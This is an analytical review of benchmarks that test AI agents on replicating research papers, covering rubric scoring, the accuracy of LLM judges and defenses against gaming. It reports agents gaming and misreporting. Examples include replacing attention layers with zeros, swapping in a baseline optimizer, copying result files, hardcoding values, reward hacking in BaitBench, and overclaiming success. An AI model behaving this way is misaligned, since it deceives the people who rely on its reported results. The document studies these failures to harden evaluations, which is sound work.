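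Abid counted 1,221 participants, who produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. About half the papers had at least one verified claim, but only 12% were fully reproduced, and 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what the agents needed or the agents tested them only on a small scale. In one logbook in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena counted five toy-scale results after running five problems from a general maths test.

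If the 242 papers with conflicting results are all among the 23% with a falsified or contested claim, they make up nearly half of that group. A commenter replying to a post by ProCreations, the participant in second place, found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that another agent had earned a verification for, word for word.

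One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical result about training, stated for a range of values that included 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values at three widths and found that it held. That participant had also seen a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each verdict matched the evidence recorded with it, and both participants got two points. ProCreations had the better test, because one counterexample inside the stated range is enough to refute a general claim.

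Some falsifications depend on how the claim was written. *Reproduction logbook*, by ProCreations, tested the claim that rewarding a model for its reasoning steps both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. In the released results for hard, unfamiliar problems, the shortcut rate fell from 0.46 to 0.38 or 0.25, depending on the version, but the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries also fell, from 0.428 to 0.031 or 0.007. ProCreations marked the whole claim false. Splitting it into two claims would have recorded that the part about shortcuts held.

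Awarding equal points for verification and falsification removed the incentive to confirm everything, but it also made volume the best way to win. ProCreations submitted 352 logbooks, more than 18 a day. The leader was 58 points ahead, and the commenter attributed the whole gap to toy and inconclusive results. Falsifying a claim could also take very little work. ProCreations rejected all six REL claims by doing arithmetic on the paper's own tables, which took a few seconds on an ordinary processor and would earn 12 points if the judge agreed. Arithmetic errors are worth finding, but finding them takes a different skill from repeating an experiment.

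Abid reports that later review confirmed some of the problems and overturned other claimed falsifications. The confirmed ones included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. In other cases, a claim had seemed to hold only because the experiments were too short for counterexamples to appear. Some authors whom the organisers contacted had agreed with the findings and started making corrections.

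A benchmark that rewards falsifications should recheck them before awarding points, starting with claims that another agent has verified. When most claims are true, even a fairly good agent can be wrong in about half of its rejections. The conflicting verifications also need rechecking, since the agent that confirmed the claim may have tested only the easy cases.

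## Partial credit and the reliability of graders

Most attempts to replicate a hard paper succeed only partly. An agent may implement most of a method correctly, run half of the experiments and match none of the published numbers. Benchmark builders have to decide how much credit such an attempt deserves. They also need a grader, usually a language model, and an estimate of how often it is wrong.

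### How PaperBench builds a score

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI designed PaperBench to measure partial progress in detail. The benchmark uses 20 spotlight and oral papers from ICML 2024. The agent gets each paper and clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It must write its own code, including a script that runs every experiment from start to finish.

When the agent finishes, the builders copy its work to a clean machine and run that script. Only output from this run can count as a result, not numbers left over from the agent's own session. The builders allowed the script up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few ran anything close to the full experiments.

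A judge then grades the submission against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the builders wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics, which the agent never sees, contain 8,316 items in total. For code items, the judge decides whether the source code appears to implement something correctly; for execution items, whether the fresh run carried out a particular step; and for result items, whether the output agrees with a particular finding, such as that removing one term from a forecasting method lowers its score in every setup. Result items alone would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

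The judge marks each item as a pass (1) or a fail (0). The builders arranged the items in a tree, with each group of items inside a larger group, and gave every item and group a weight $w$ for its importance relative to its neighbours. The score of a group $v$ is the weighted average of the scores of its members $c$:

$$S(v)=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,S(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Repeating this up to the top of the tree gives the paper's replication score, and the benchmark score is the average over the 20 papers.

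In the original tests, each model had three attempts per paper, with up to 12 hours for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6.0% or less. The ranking depended on the program used to run the model. When Starace and colleagues stopped the agents from finishing early and prompted them to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. These models are now long out of date.

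Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were studying for one. They collected three attempts at each of four papers and let the best attempt at each continue after the first week. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours, the human score was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The table breaks the scores down by type of item.

| Kind of item | Number of items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 papers) | Best human attempts (3 papers) |
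|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Claude's 21.0% therefore came almost entirely from code that looked right. Even the experts matched few of the results in 48 hours.

### A score of 52.5% with no results

Suppose a rubric has a code group with weight 2, an execution group with weight 1 and a results group with weight 1. Agent A scores 0.8 on code, 0.5 on execution and 0 on results:

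$$\frac{2(0.8)+1(0.5)+1(0)}{4}=0.525$$

Agent A gets 52.5% without reproducing a single result. Agent B also gets 52.5%, with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on the three groups. It writes less of the code correctly than A but matches more than half of the results. If the builders had given the results group a weight of 2 and the code group a weight of 1, A would have dropped to 32.5% and B would have risen to 55%.

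A replication score is the share of available marks that an agent earned, and the benchmark's builders decided how to allocate those marks. It doesn't measure the share of a paper's findings that the agent reproduced or the probability that the paper is right. On PaperBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.0% on code items, nothing on the others, and 3.2% overall. GPT-4o scored 7.7% on code items, almost nothing on the others, and 4.1% overall. Code items therefore seem to carry between half and two-thirds of the weight, although they make up only 44% of the items. An agent that wrote flawless code but never ran it could probably score more than 50%.

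The number of items is also a poor measure of how much evidence supports a score. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963 of the 8,316 items but counts for only a twentieth of the total score. Nobody knows what the highest attainable score is. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because that code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

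### Whether results should act as a gate

A gate is a rule that withholds credit unless the agent matches the results. The argument for a gate is that an attempt with no results hasn't tested the paper's claim, however good its code looks. Credit for code is also uncertain because, as Starace and colleagues acknowledge, a judge usually can't establish that code is correct without running it. Their cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code items, and o1's scores on it correlated at 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark. That correlation is weak, especially since the code items count towards both scores.

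But a strict gate would have made PaperBench almost useless in 2025. Claude matched 0.7% of the results by weight, and o1 and GPT-4o matched none in the main tests, so a gated score could not have shown that o1 was better than GPT-4o. A gate also makes the whole score depend on the part of an attempt most exposed to seed noise and unreported conditions. In RECLAIM, partial results separated the agents much better than full ones. Among the 33 papers without released weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9, but they fully reproduced 9 and 5, respectively.

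The best solution is probably to report the two measurements separately, with the rate of matched results as the headline figure and partial credit to show where attempts fail. If the builders want a single number, they could cap the credit for code and execution at half the marks until the agent matches the result the code was meant to produce. Any score above 50% would then require at least one matched result. The cap depends on a record of which rubric items depend on which others. PaperBench's rubrics don't have one, though Starace and colleagues suggest adding it.

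### Grading where the number came from

RECLAIM scores attempts from 0 to 10 and caps those that miss their target at 7, so they can't reach the 8 needed to count as a reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues also put provenance, meaning how the agent obtained its number, ahead of the number itself.

| Score | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | The right experiment ran and met the target, and the number is traceable to that run |
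| 6–7 | The right quantity, properly measured, but off target or with an unresolved deviation |
| 2–5 | An honest attempt that failed, ran out of resources or went substantially wrong |
| 1 | No evidence that anything ran, and no pretence that it did |
| 0 | A copied, invented or otherwise misrepresented result |

Under this scale, an agent that runs the right experiment can get 7 even if its result is off, while one that reports exactly the right value without running the experiment gets 0. An agent that computes its answer from a results file the authors released gets at most 4 if it admits this, and 0 if it presents the number as its own measurement, because the file would give the same answer even if the paper were wrong.

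The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, has about 25 rounds to read files and run short scripts. It can recompute a metric from saved predictions but never repeats the experiment. It records every problem with a severity, and ordinary code then applies the score caps. Any high-severity problem sets the score to 0, whatever the judge awarded. If the judge awards 6 or more but also records that it found no evidence of execution, the code reduces the score to 1. These caps prevent the judge from passing an attempt in which it has found a fabricated number. They don't make the judge more accurate, since it still decides what happened and how severe each problem was.

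The scores are ordered categories that are not equally spaced, so averaging them is risky. Salunkhe and colleagues still use the mean as their primary measure. On the 34 papers with full releases, Muse Spark 1.2 has a higher mean than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (5.47 against 5.29), although it reproduced only 9 of them and DeepSeek reproduced 14. Muse Spark earned more partial credit on the papers it failed to reproduce, which may be useful to know, but few readers would call Muse Spark the better replicator on these 34 papers.

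### Rubrics that a language model writes

Writing rubrics with a paper's authors is slow. For Replica, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for every task from a short general prompt, without showing it the original figure. The judge, a Codex agent running GPT-5.5, does see the figure. It has 10 minutes to examine the evaluated agent's code, files and full transcript, and it can rerun parts of the work.

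Having models write the rubrics makes hundreds of tasks feasible, but the papers' authors haven't confirmed what each rubric treats as essential. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that the best models of the time could summarise papers very well but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding may no longer hold. Without author review, the main way to check whether the rubrics work is to compare the resulting grades with those of human experts.

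### How the builders checked their judges

Starace and colleagues built a separate test called JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, had people grade every rubric item, and compared the judge's marks with theirs. A judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing, for $66 per submission. A judge based on o1 reached 0.84 for $830. The o3-mini judge was best on result items (0.94) and worst on code items (0.72). This weakness matters for PaperBench because code items supplied nearly all of the agents' marks.

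RECLAIM's F1 of 0.82 is based on grades from three people, who divided up all 396 attempts that had started and graded them without seeing the judge's scores. Only one person graded each attempt, so there is no measure of how often two people would have disagreed.

Falck and colleagues had 20 researchers with or working towards PhDs rank several attempts at the same task from best to worst, rather than give each a pass or fail verdict. They collected 117 rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge and the experts had a tau of 0.19, which means they agreed on about 60% of pairs. Two experts agreed on about 65% (tau of 0.30), and two runs of the judge agreed on about 83% (tau of 0.66).

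Falck and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, the tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler judge that used one general prompt for every task, so agreement on ordinary tasks is presumably higher. But the simpler judge agreed with the experts almost as well (0.15), so there is only thin evidence that the task-specific rubrics capture what experts value. The scores from Falck and colleagues' judge agree closely between runs, which is useful for training an agent because it means less noise. This doesn't show that the scores are right, since a judge with a consistent bias would also give similar scores each time.

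Falck and colleagues also had experts compare attempts by their own agent, Faraday, with attempts by Claude and Codex. The experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both others in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Falck and colleagues had selected cases in which the judge gave Faraday a large advantage, so the result supports the judge's clearest verdicts but not its close ones.

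### What an F1 score leaves out

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge found. If $TP$ is the number of passes they agree on, $FP$ the number of false passes and $FN$ the number of missed passes, then

$$F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The F1 formula leaves out correctly identified failures, so a judge's score depends on how common successes are. Suppose a judge recognises 85% of real successes and 95% of real failures. Its F1 is 0.89 if half of all attempts succeed, but 0.61 if only 5% do.

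The similar figures for PaperBench and RECLAIM don't show that the two judges are equally good, because PaperBench's figure is for small individual items, averaged over papers, and RECLAIM's is for verdicts on whole attempts, most of which failed. One wrong item out of several hundred barely changes a PaperBench score, but one wrong verdict in RECLAIM turns a failure into a success. Replica's tau measures the order of attempts, so it can't be converted into either figure.

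F1 also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. RECLAIM's judge passed 73 of the 396 attempts, or 18%. If human graders also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 means that both passed the same 60 and each passed 13 that the other rejected. But the F1 would be the same if the human graders had passed only 51, all among the judge's 73, or 105, including all 73. The true success rate could be anywhere from 13% to 27%.

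### Judges that check agents' work

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative figures. Its dataset contains 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether an agent's output meets one criterion. People labeled each case twice and settled disagreements. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern coding sessions, which average about 49,000 tokens. None are replication attempts, but the coding sessions are similar to what a replication judge has to read.

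Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the criteria that an output met and the criteria that it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding sessions, at 89.4%. Individual human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as a trained person. The models may do worse in practice, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, about 6% of the original set.

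The judges commonly accepted partial evidence as if the agent had met the whole criterion, and they also commonly added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. In *Agent-ValueBench (2026)*, a benchmark of the values that agents act on, a language model and human graders agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common disagreement, the model gave full marks for a criterion that the human graders thought the agent had only partly met.

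When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding session into one request, every model they tested judged less accurately, often by more than 10 points. PaperBench's judge grades one item at a time, which is expensive but looks like the right choice. Taking a majority vote over three to five runs of the same judge helped, but more runs added little because voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Combining different models might help more, since any two of GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude shared, on average, only about a fifth of their mistakes on coding sessions.

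### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

Benchmark builders need to know a judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it passes) and specificity (the share of real failures it rejects) to see how its mistakes affect the results. A judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90%, about the same as the best judge of coding sessions.

Suppose agents make 2,000 attempts and 5% of them, or 100, really succeed. The judge passes 85 of those. It also wrongly passes 5% of the 1,900 failures, which is 95. The benchmark records 180 successes, a rate of 9%, and 53% of the recorded successes are false. The distortion depends on the true rate:

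| True success rate | Recorded rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 53% |
| 20% | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 45% | 6% |
| 80% | 69% | 1% |

The judge's mistakes make weak agents look better than they are on a hard benchmark and strong agents look worse on an easy one. They also shrink the differences between agents. If one agent truly succeeds 5% of the time and another 15%, the benchmark records 9% and 17%, which reduces a threefold advantage to less than twofold.

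If $p$ is the true rate, $q$ the recorded rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the example, the estimator gives (0.09 + 0.95 − 1)/0.80 = 0.05, or 5%.

The formula works only if $Se+Sp$ is greater than 1, which means the judge does better than chance. The builders must also measure both rates on attempts like the ones they are correcting. A judge that is 95% specific on clumsy attempts from last year's agents may be much less specific on a new agent that writes persuasive reports about failed runs. If the rates differ between agents, each agent needs its own correction. Errors in the human grades used to measure the rates also limit the accuracy of the corrected figure.

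Builders need many human grades to measure the judge's specificity precisely. Checking the judge against about 300 human-graded failures would establish a specificity of 95% only to within about 2.5 points. With the sensitivity fixed at 85%, a recorded rate of 9% could then correspond to a true rate anywhere from 2% to 8%. The formula can also turn a recorded rate of 4% into about −1%, which would mean either that the sample was unlucky or that the judge is more specific on these attempts than the builders thought.

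An F1 score alone is not enough to apply the correction to RECLAIM. If people and the judge each passed 73 attempts, 60 of them the same, the judge's sensitivity would be 82% and its specificity 96%. If both rates were the same for every agent, MiniMax's recorded 10% would become about 8% and DeepSeek's 27% about 29%. Publishing the four counts of agreement and disagreement, ideally for each agent, would let readers apply the correction properly.

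When successes are rare, it is often simpler to have people check every attempt that the judge passes. In the invented example, that means 180 checks instead of 2,000, and it removes all 95 false successes if the people are right. The builders would still need to check a random sample of the rejected attempts to estimate how many real successes the judge missed. For RECLAIM, checking every passed attempt would take only 73 checks.

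## Preventing scores earned without replication

Gaming means raising a score in ways that don't replicate the original. It can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that swaps in an easier experiment because the real one keeps crashing can get the same undeserved credit as one that invents a number. Salunkhe and colleagues told RECLAIM's agents never to fabricate or hard-code a result and warned them that an adversarial auditor would trace every number, but the judge still disqualified 55 of the 400 runs.

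The judge records each problem as a flag, and 53 of the disqualified runs had at least one high-severity flag, which is enough for a zero. The rubric names these kinds:

- a constant written into the code
- a figure echoed from the paper
- results that the agent scored against its own answers
- the wrong data split, dataset or model size
- an easier metric than the one in the claim
- an old results file
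- the benchmark's own answer key
- any other break between a number and the run that should have produced it

The judge raised 641 flags in all, but not every flag is an accusation. For example, one low-severity flag records a repair to the TabDPT script that DeepSeek-V4-Flash openly reported.

### Numbers that no experiment produced

An agent can copy the published result from the paper. Copying is harder to notice when the agent has also done real work. In nine RECLAIM runs, the main failure was that the agent got a number that missed the target, found a passing number in a file shipped with the paper's code, and reported that instead. To catch this, the judge looks for the command that produced each number and compares file dates with the time of the run.

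Agents can also write a program that prints a chosen value instead of measuring one. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 results in 144 AI-written papers by reading and running the accompanying code. The agent confirmed half of the results, couldn't verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% across sources.

They counted any mismatch between the paper and the code, or between reported and actual results, as "fabricated", which is a strong word for it. By their breakdown, hardcoded or simulated values account for about 35% of these mismatches. Wrong formulas, steps in the wrong order and bugs account for another 37%, and many of those could be honest mistakes. People confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the checker found in a sample of 30 papers but didn't search for any it had missed, so the true rate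 of mismatches could be higher.

One of the scripts set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported 85.5% ± 4.5%. RECLAIM instructs its judge to search the code for the reported value. That search would find nothing here, so the judge would also have to read the evaluation script. Reading only the paper is much less effective. AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text, missed over 85% of the fabrications that Chen and colleagues detected in conference submissions.

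Benchmark builders can expose a hardcoded result by changing something and running the evaluation again. EuroSAT, the satellite image dataset in the SharpZO target, has ten categories, so a real classifier's accuracy should fall to roughly 10% if the builders shuffle the test labels. A script that prints 79.42%, with or without noise, will still do so. This check needs no retraining and places almost no burden on honest agents, but it can't detect an agent that ran a real experiment of the wrong kind.

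### The right number from an easier experiment

One RECLAIM paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers, which relate words to each other, with a faster calculation fitted to imitate them. The target was a 1.20-fold speedup. When the agent, MiniMax-M2.7, fell short with a faithful version, it made those layers return zeros. This was faster because it skipped the calculation that the method depends on, and the judge gave it a score of zero.

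Another paper proposes a training rule for compressed image classifiers and has no released code. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the rule from the paper and got 11.8% accuracy after two passes through the data, while a standard optimizer got 83.3%. The agent therefore switched to the standard optimizer, reached 89.26% compared with the published 79.01%, and reported success. The judge concluded that the agent had run something close to the baseline that the paper argues against.

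That result was too high to pass a 5% tolerance, but a substituted experiment can also produce a score that passes. LayerNorm Scaling, a change to a language model's architecture, has a published perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). In the released code, selecting the method didn't switch it on because of a mismatch in an option's name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed the fault, then measured 24.93 with the method and 25.07 with the ordinary architecture. Both are within 5% of 25.76, so an agent that missed the fault could have passed without using the method. The judge can't detect this from the score alone and has to check that the run included the features the claim depends on.

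Participants are most tempted to replace replication with easier tests when they earn credit across many papers. In the ICML 2026 challenge, some logbooks recorded the same generic test of a language model for papers on unrelated subjects. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told their judge not to trust the conclusions stated in a logbook and rechecked every claimed falsification. Rechecking falsifications doesn't catch an irrelevant test that seems to confirm a claim. Organisers could require participants to state what result would count against the paper before they run anything, since a generic test usually has no such result. They could also search for repeated code, though honest participants reuse code too.

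### Choosing the split, the seed or the settings

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested how often agents exploit flaws in the data they are working with. They asked seven agents to build the best predictive model they could for small artificial datasets. Each agent could measure its score on a public test set, and the researchers kept a second test set hidden. In one task, the rows came from groups, such as users or devices, and the value to predict was

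$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

An agent can learn the first term from the features $x$. The offset $b_e$ is fixed for each group and unrelated to the features. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can do very well on the public test set by looking up each group's typical value. This doesn't work on the hidden test set because its groups are new.

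Judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the task intends. The rate was 82.5% on the task with groups, but 16.3% on a task where the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn. These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating, because the judges also counted ordinary optimisation that ended up relying on the shortcut. Using a group's past values is also normal practice when the same groups will appear again. But in most of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agents showed some awareness of the shortcut.

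Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. More specific rules may work better. In a preliminary trial on another benchmark, Prasad and colleagues saw cheating in four of five runs after removing rules against particular cheats, such as training on the test data, and in none of four runs with them in place. This is very little evidence, and the runs had different time limits, but specific rules don't hinder agents that don't cheat.

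In a replication benchmark, test data that leak into training help an agent most when a higher score is always better, as it is for most of RECLAIM's 35 targets that require beating a threshold or a baseline. Builders can defend against this as BaitBench does, by evaluating the agent's model on examples it has never seen. Those examples have no published value to compare against, so the builders have to do a reference run.

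An agent that reports only the result from its best seed inflates its score, just as an author who does so inflates a paper's results. Benchmark builders can prevent this by choosing the seeds themselves and averaging the results of all runs.

When the target is a particular value, an agent can also adjust its settings until its score matches. Suppose a paper reports 80% and the benchmark accepts scores within 5% of that value, from 76% to 84%. An agent's code contains a mistake, and across reasonable settings it scores 74% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One setting has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 58% with five settings and 82% with ten. Rerunning the passing setting with new seeds won't do much to expose the problem if that setting really does raise the score.

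Honest debugging can have the same effect. RECLAIM's instructions include "a miss starts debugging", which is good advice, but an agent has less reason to look for mistakes once its number is inside the tolerance. The builders could judge the agent on a second result that it didn't tune for. SharpZO tests 11 tasks, so an agent could develop its code on EuroSAT and submit it before the builders name another task to run it on. A lucky combination of settings and mistakes is less likely to match both published values. If the paper used different settings for each task, the agent would need to know them.

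The same flexibility can produce false failures. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argued that common choices in designing and analyzing a replication can make a finding seem to fail when the data support it. They examined a dispute over whether asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" makes them more likely to vote.

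Suppose a method has a true lead of 2.0 points over a baseline, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.8. One run of each will show no lead about 4% of the time. An agent that runs five such pairs and reports the worst will find no lead 18% of the time. This matters in contests like the ICML challenge, where refuting a claim earned as many points as reproducing it.

Psychologists try to limit this freedom by registering a plan before they see any results. An agent could do the same by submitting its settings, data split, number of seeds and analysis to a place where it can't edit them. RECLAIM's agents keep a plan, but each update replaces the last one, so it works as a to-do list rather than a registration. The agent should register its plan between debugging and the final run, because it can't plan fixes for crashes it hasn't seen. If it later finds a real bug, it can register a second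 plan and report the results of both.

Registration doesn't stop an agent from tuning towards the published number during debugging. Bryan and colleagues argue that registration isn't an adequate remedy for false failures either, since a replicator can register a poor design. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk of poor designs by making most of the design choices themselves.

### Finding the answer or remembering it

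PaperBench lets agents browse the web but bans them from using the authors' code. Each paper has a list of banned websites, which includes the authors' repository and other known replications. Starace and colleagues search the agent's logs for those addresses, check any matches by hand, and give a score of zero to any attempt that used a banned site. This search can miss a copy of the code at another address or inside an installable software package.

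Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied how often web-searching agents come across test answers, using six sets of medical questions. On one older set, their main agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of questions.

They also recorded suspicious addresses in the search results, such as sites that host datasets or exam questions. On MedXpertQA, a newer question set, these addresses appeared for 41% of the questions, but the agent found the answer for only 1%. If the researchers had disqualified every run with a suspicious address, the agent would not have seen the answer in nearly all of the disqualified runs.

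Wang and colleagues say that this contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, which seems too high an estimate of what leaked answers contributed. The figure apparently comes from a set of 149 questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no suspicious search results. It found leaked answers to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 questions, but it scored 97% without search and only 99% with it.

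Partial leaks probably matter more for replication than for exam questions. Seeing a question without its answer didn't consistently help the agents, but an agent that sees part of the authors' code has less to write.

Wang and colleagues recommend making every agent search the same closed collection of sources. This works only if the collection doesn't contain the answers. One commercial agent, which seemed to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for 100 ordinary exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles. A closed collection also hinders honest replicators, who need software, datasets and documentation from all over the web. As a compromise, RECLAIM removes general web search but lets agents open addresses they already know or can work out. According to its instructions, guessing addresses can waste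 tens of steps.

RECLAIM's own answers are now online too. Salunkhe and colleagues released the frozen configurations that agents aren't supposed to see, along with transcripts of the graded runs, including the successful ones. This lets outsiders check the benchmark, but a future agent could read how an earlier one succeeded. Benchmark builders could keep some papers private, or publish the transcripts only after replacing the papers.

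If an agent remembers a paper's code from training, its logs may show nothing unusual. The obvious defence is to use papers newer than the agent's training data, and builders should judge this by the date of the first preprint. TabDPT is a NeurIPS 2025 paper, but its preprint dates from October 2024. Replacing the papers makes scores harder to compare between years and gives builders less time to find errors in the new ones. It also doesn't stop an agent from copying the reported result from the paper it is given.

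### Reports that claim too much

Trusting the agents' own reports would have raised RECLAIM's success count from 73 to 128, and its success rate from 18% to 32%. At least 63 of the 128 claims must have been wrong by the judge's standard, more than the difference of 55, because one agent claimed fewer successes than it had earned.

Some overclaims look more like confusion than dishonesty. In the TTPL target, the published value of 3.25% is for a version with one component switched off. Qwen3.6-27B tried to switch it off, but the paper's script treats the word "False" as true, so the component stayed on and the result was 2.86%. The agent noticed the bug but later failed to account for it and reported a successful reproduction. The judge gave it 6 out of 10. Muse Spark's attempt with the standard optimizer scored zero, partly because its claim of success contradicted its own numbers. Qwen's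 claim also contradicted its numbers, so the size of the penalty depended on how the judge interpreted the mistake.

On another paper, MiniMax-M2.7, the agent that had replaced attention with zeros, reported that it had fallen short, with 39% accuracy against a published figure of about 46%. It scored 6, the same as Qwen, so it gained nothing by reporting honestly. Builders should keep agents' opinions of their own results out of the success rate, as RECLAIM does, and publish how often each agent claims a success that the judge rejects.

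### Rerunning the work and tracing the numbers

PaperBench reruns each submission on a clean machine, but this doesn't catch every kind of gaming. A script that prints a constant, or runs an easier experiment than the paper's, will produce the same result again. An honest agent can also lose credit if its script depends on a package or file missing from the new machine, so benchmark builders should let agents test their scripts on a clean copy of that machine before submitting.

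RECLAIM requires agents to provide a command that regenerates their number from scratch, but the judge doesn't repeat any training or evaluation. Running these commands for the 73 confirmed successes would be fairly cheap. If those runs used the average 4.8 GPU-hours each, rerunning them would take at most about 350 GPU-hours and cost $700, and probably less, because much of an agent's GPU time goes on debugging.

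Tracing each number to its run catches more kinds of gaming than a rerun does, because the judge can also see what the agent ran and what it tried first. This method depends on genuine logs. RECLAIM's software saves its record of the agent's commands in a folder that the agent can edit, and has no check that would detect a change. Nothing suggests that an agent did this, but the builders could rule it out by saving a second copy where the agent can't edit it, without affecting honest agents.

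Tracing can also be unfair to an agent that did the work but lost the evidence, for example because the system killed a job before the job saved its log. Under RECLAIM's instructions, the judge gives zero to a matching value that it can't trace. An untraceable result shouldn't count as a success, but unless there is evidence of copying, the judge should record it as unverified rather than as misconduct.

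### Hiding or changing the target

AutoExperiment removes the numerical results from the paper so that an agent can't copy them or tune towards them. To do this properly, benchmark builders have to remove the results from the abstract, tables, figures and released files, and block access to the original paper online.

Hiding the reported numbers also prevents agents from checking their work against them, as good replicators do. In RECLAIM, when agents rebuilt a method successfully, they compared the new part with a reported value before spending much computing time on it. Skipping this check was the most common mistake.

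Agents can check their work against a paper's baseline scores, so builders can hide the target score and leave the baselines visible. In one failed attempt, MiniMax-M2.7's version of a baseline scored 54.2%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. This was a clear sign that something was wrong, but the agent carried on and finished at 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. Hiding the target does little good if the method beats its baseline by only two points, because the baseline's score is then close enough to the target to pass a 5% tolerance.

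A decoy is a false target value that the benchmark's builders give the agent. For instance, they could say that SharpZO reaches 86% on EuroSAT when their own reference run gives about 79%. An honest replication should get about 79%, and a result near 86% suggests that the agent copied the number or tuned towards it. If an agent does this on 10% of papers, ten decoys have a 65% chance of exposing it at least once, and twenty have an 88% chance. Decoys don't catch an agent that substitutes a different experiment or remembers the real value.

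Decoys, which are deliberately altered published values, can badly mislead honest agents. An agent that correctly gets 79% could see that its result doesn't match the altered value and use the rest of its budget looking for a mistake that doesn't exist, or damage working code. Builders should use decoys for only a few papers and leave those papers out of the success rate. A benchmark that already includes false claims has less need for decoys, since the published values for those claims are already wrong.

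It's probably better to ask the agent for a number that isn't in the paper. After reproducing SharpZO's published result with 16 training examples per category, for example, an agent could run the method with 12. It can still check its work against the published value, but it has no published answer for the new setting to copy, remember or tune towards. The benchmark's builders need a reference run to know the right answer. The new result tests whether the agent can carry out the method, not whether the published claim is true, so it should supplement the original target.

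### Penalties

RECLAIM's scale gives an agent some reason to be honest. Say a fabricated success would score 8 if undetected and 0 if caught. When an honest near miss would score 6, fabricating raises the agent's expected score only if the judge catches less than 25% of fabrications. When the honest attempt would score 2, fabricating raises the expected score unless the judge catches at least 75%. A plain success rate gives a failing agent no such reason to be honest, because an honest failure and a detected fabrication both score 0.

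Builders could make a detected fabrication worse than a failure by subtracting successes from the agent's total. If the deduction is $L$ successes, fabricating lowers the agent's expected total when the judge detects more than $1/(1+L)$ of fabrications. But judges also wrongly accuse honest agents. The last column of this table shows the recorded success rate of an honest agent that succeeds in 27% of its attempts, if the judge wrongly accuses it in 3% of them.

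| Deduction for a detected fabrication | Detection rate needed to deter it | Honest agent's recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26% |
| 1 success | 50% | 23% |
| 4 successes | 20% | 14% |

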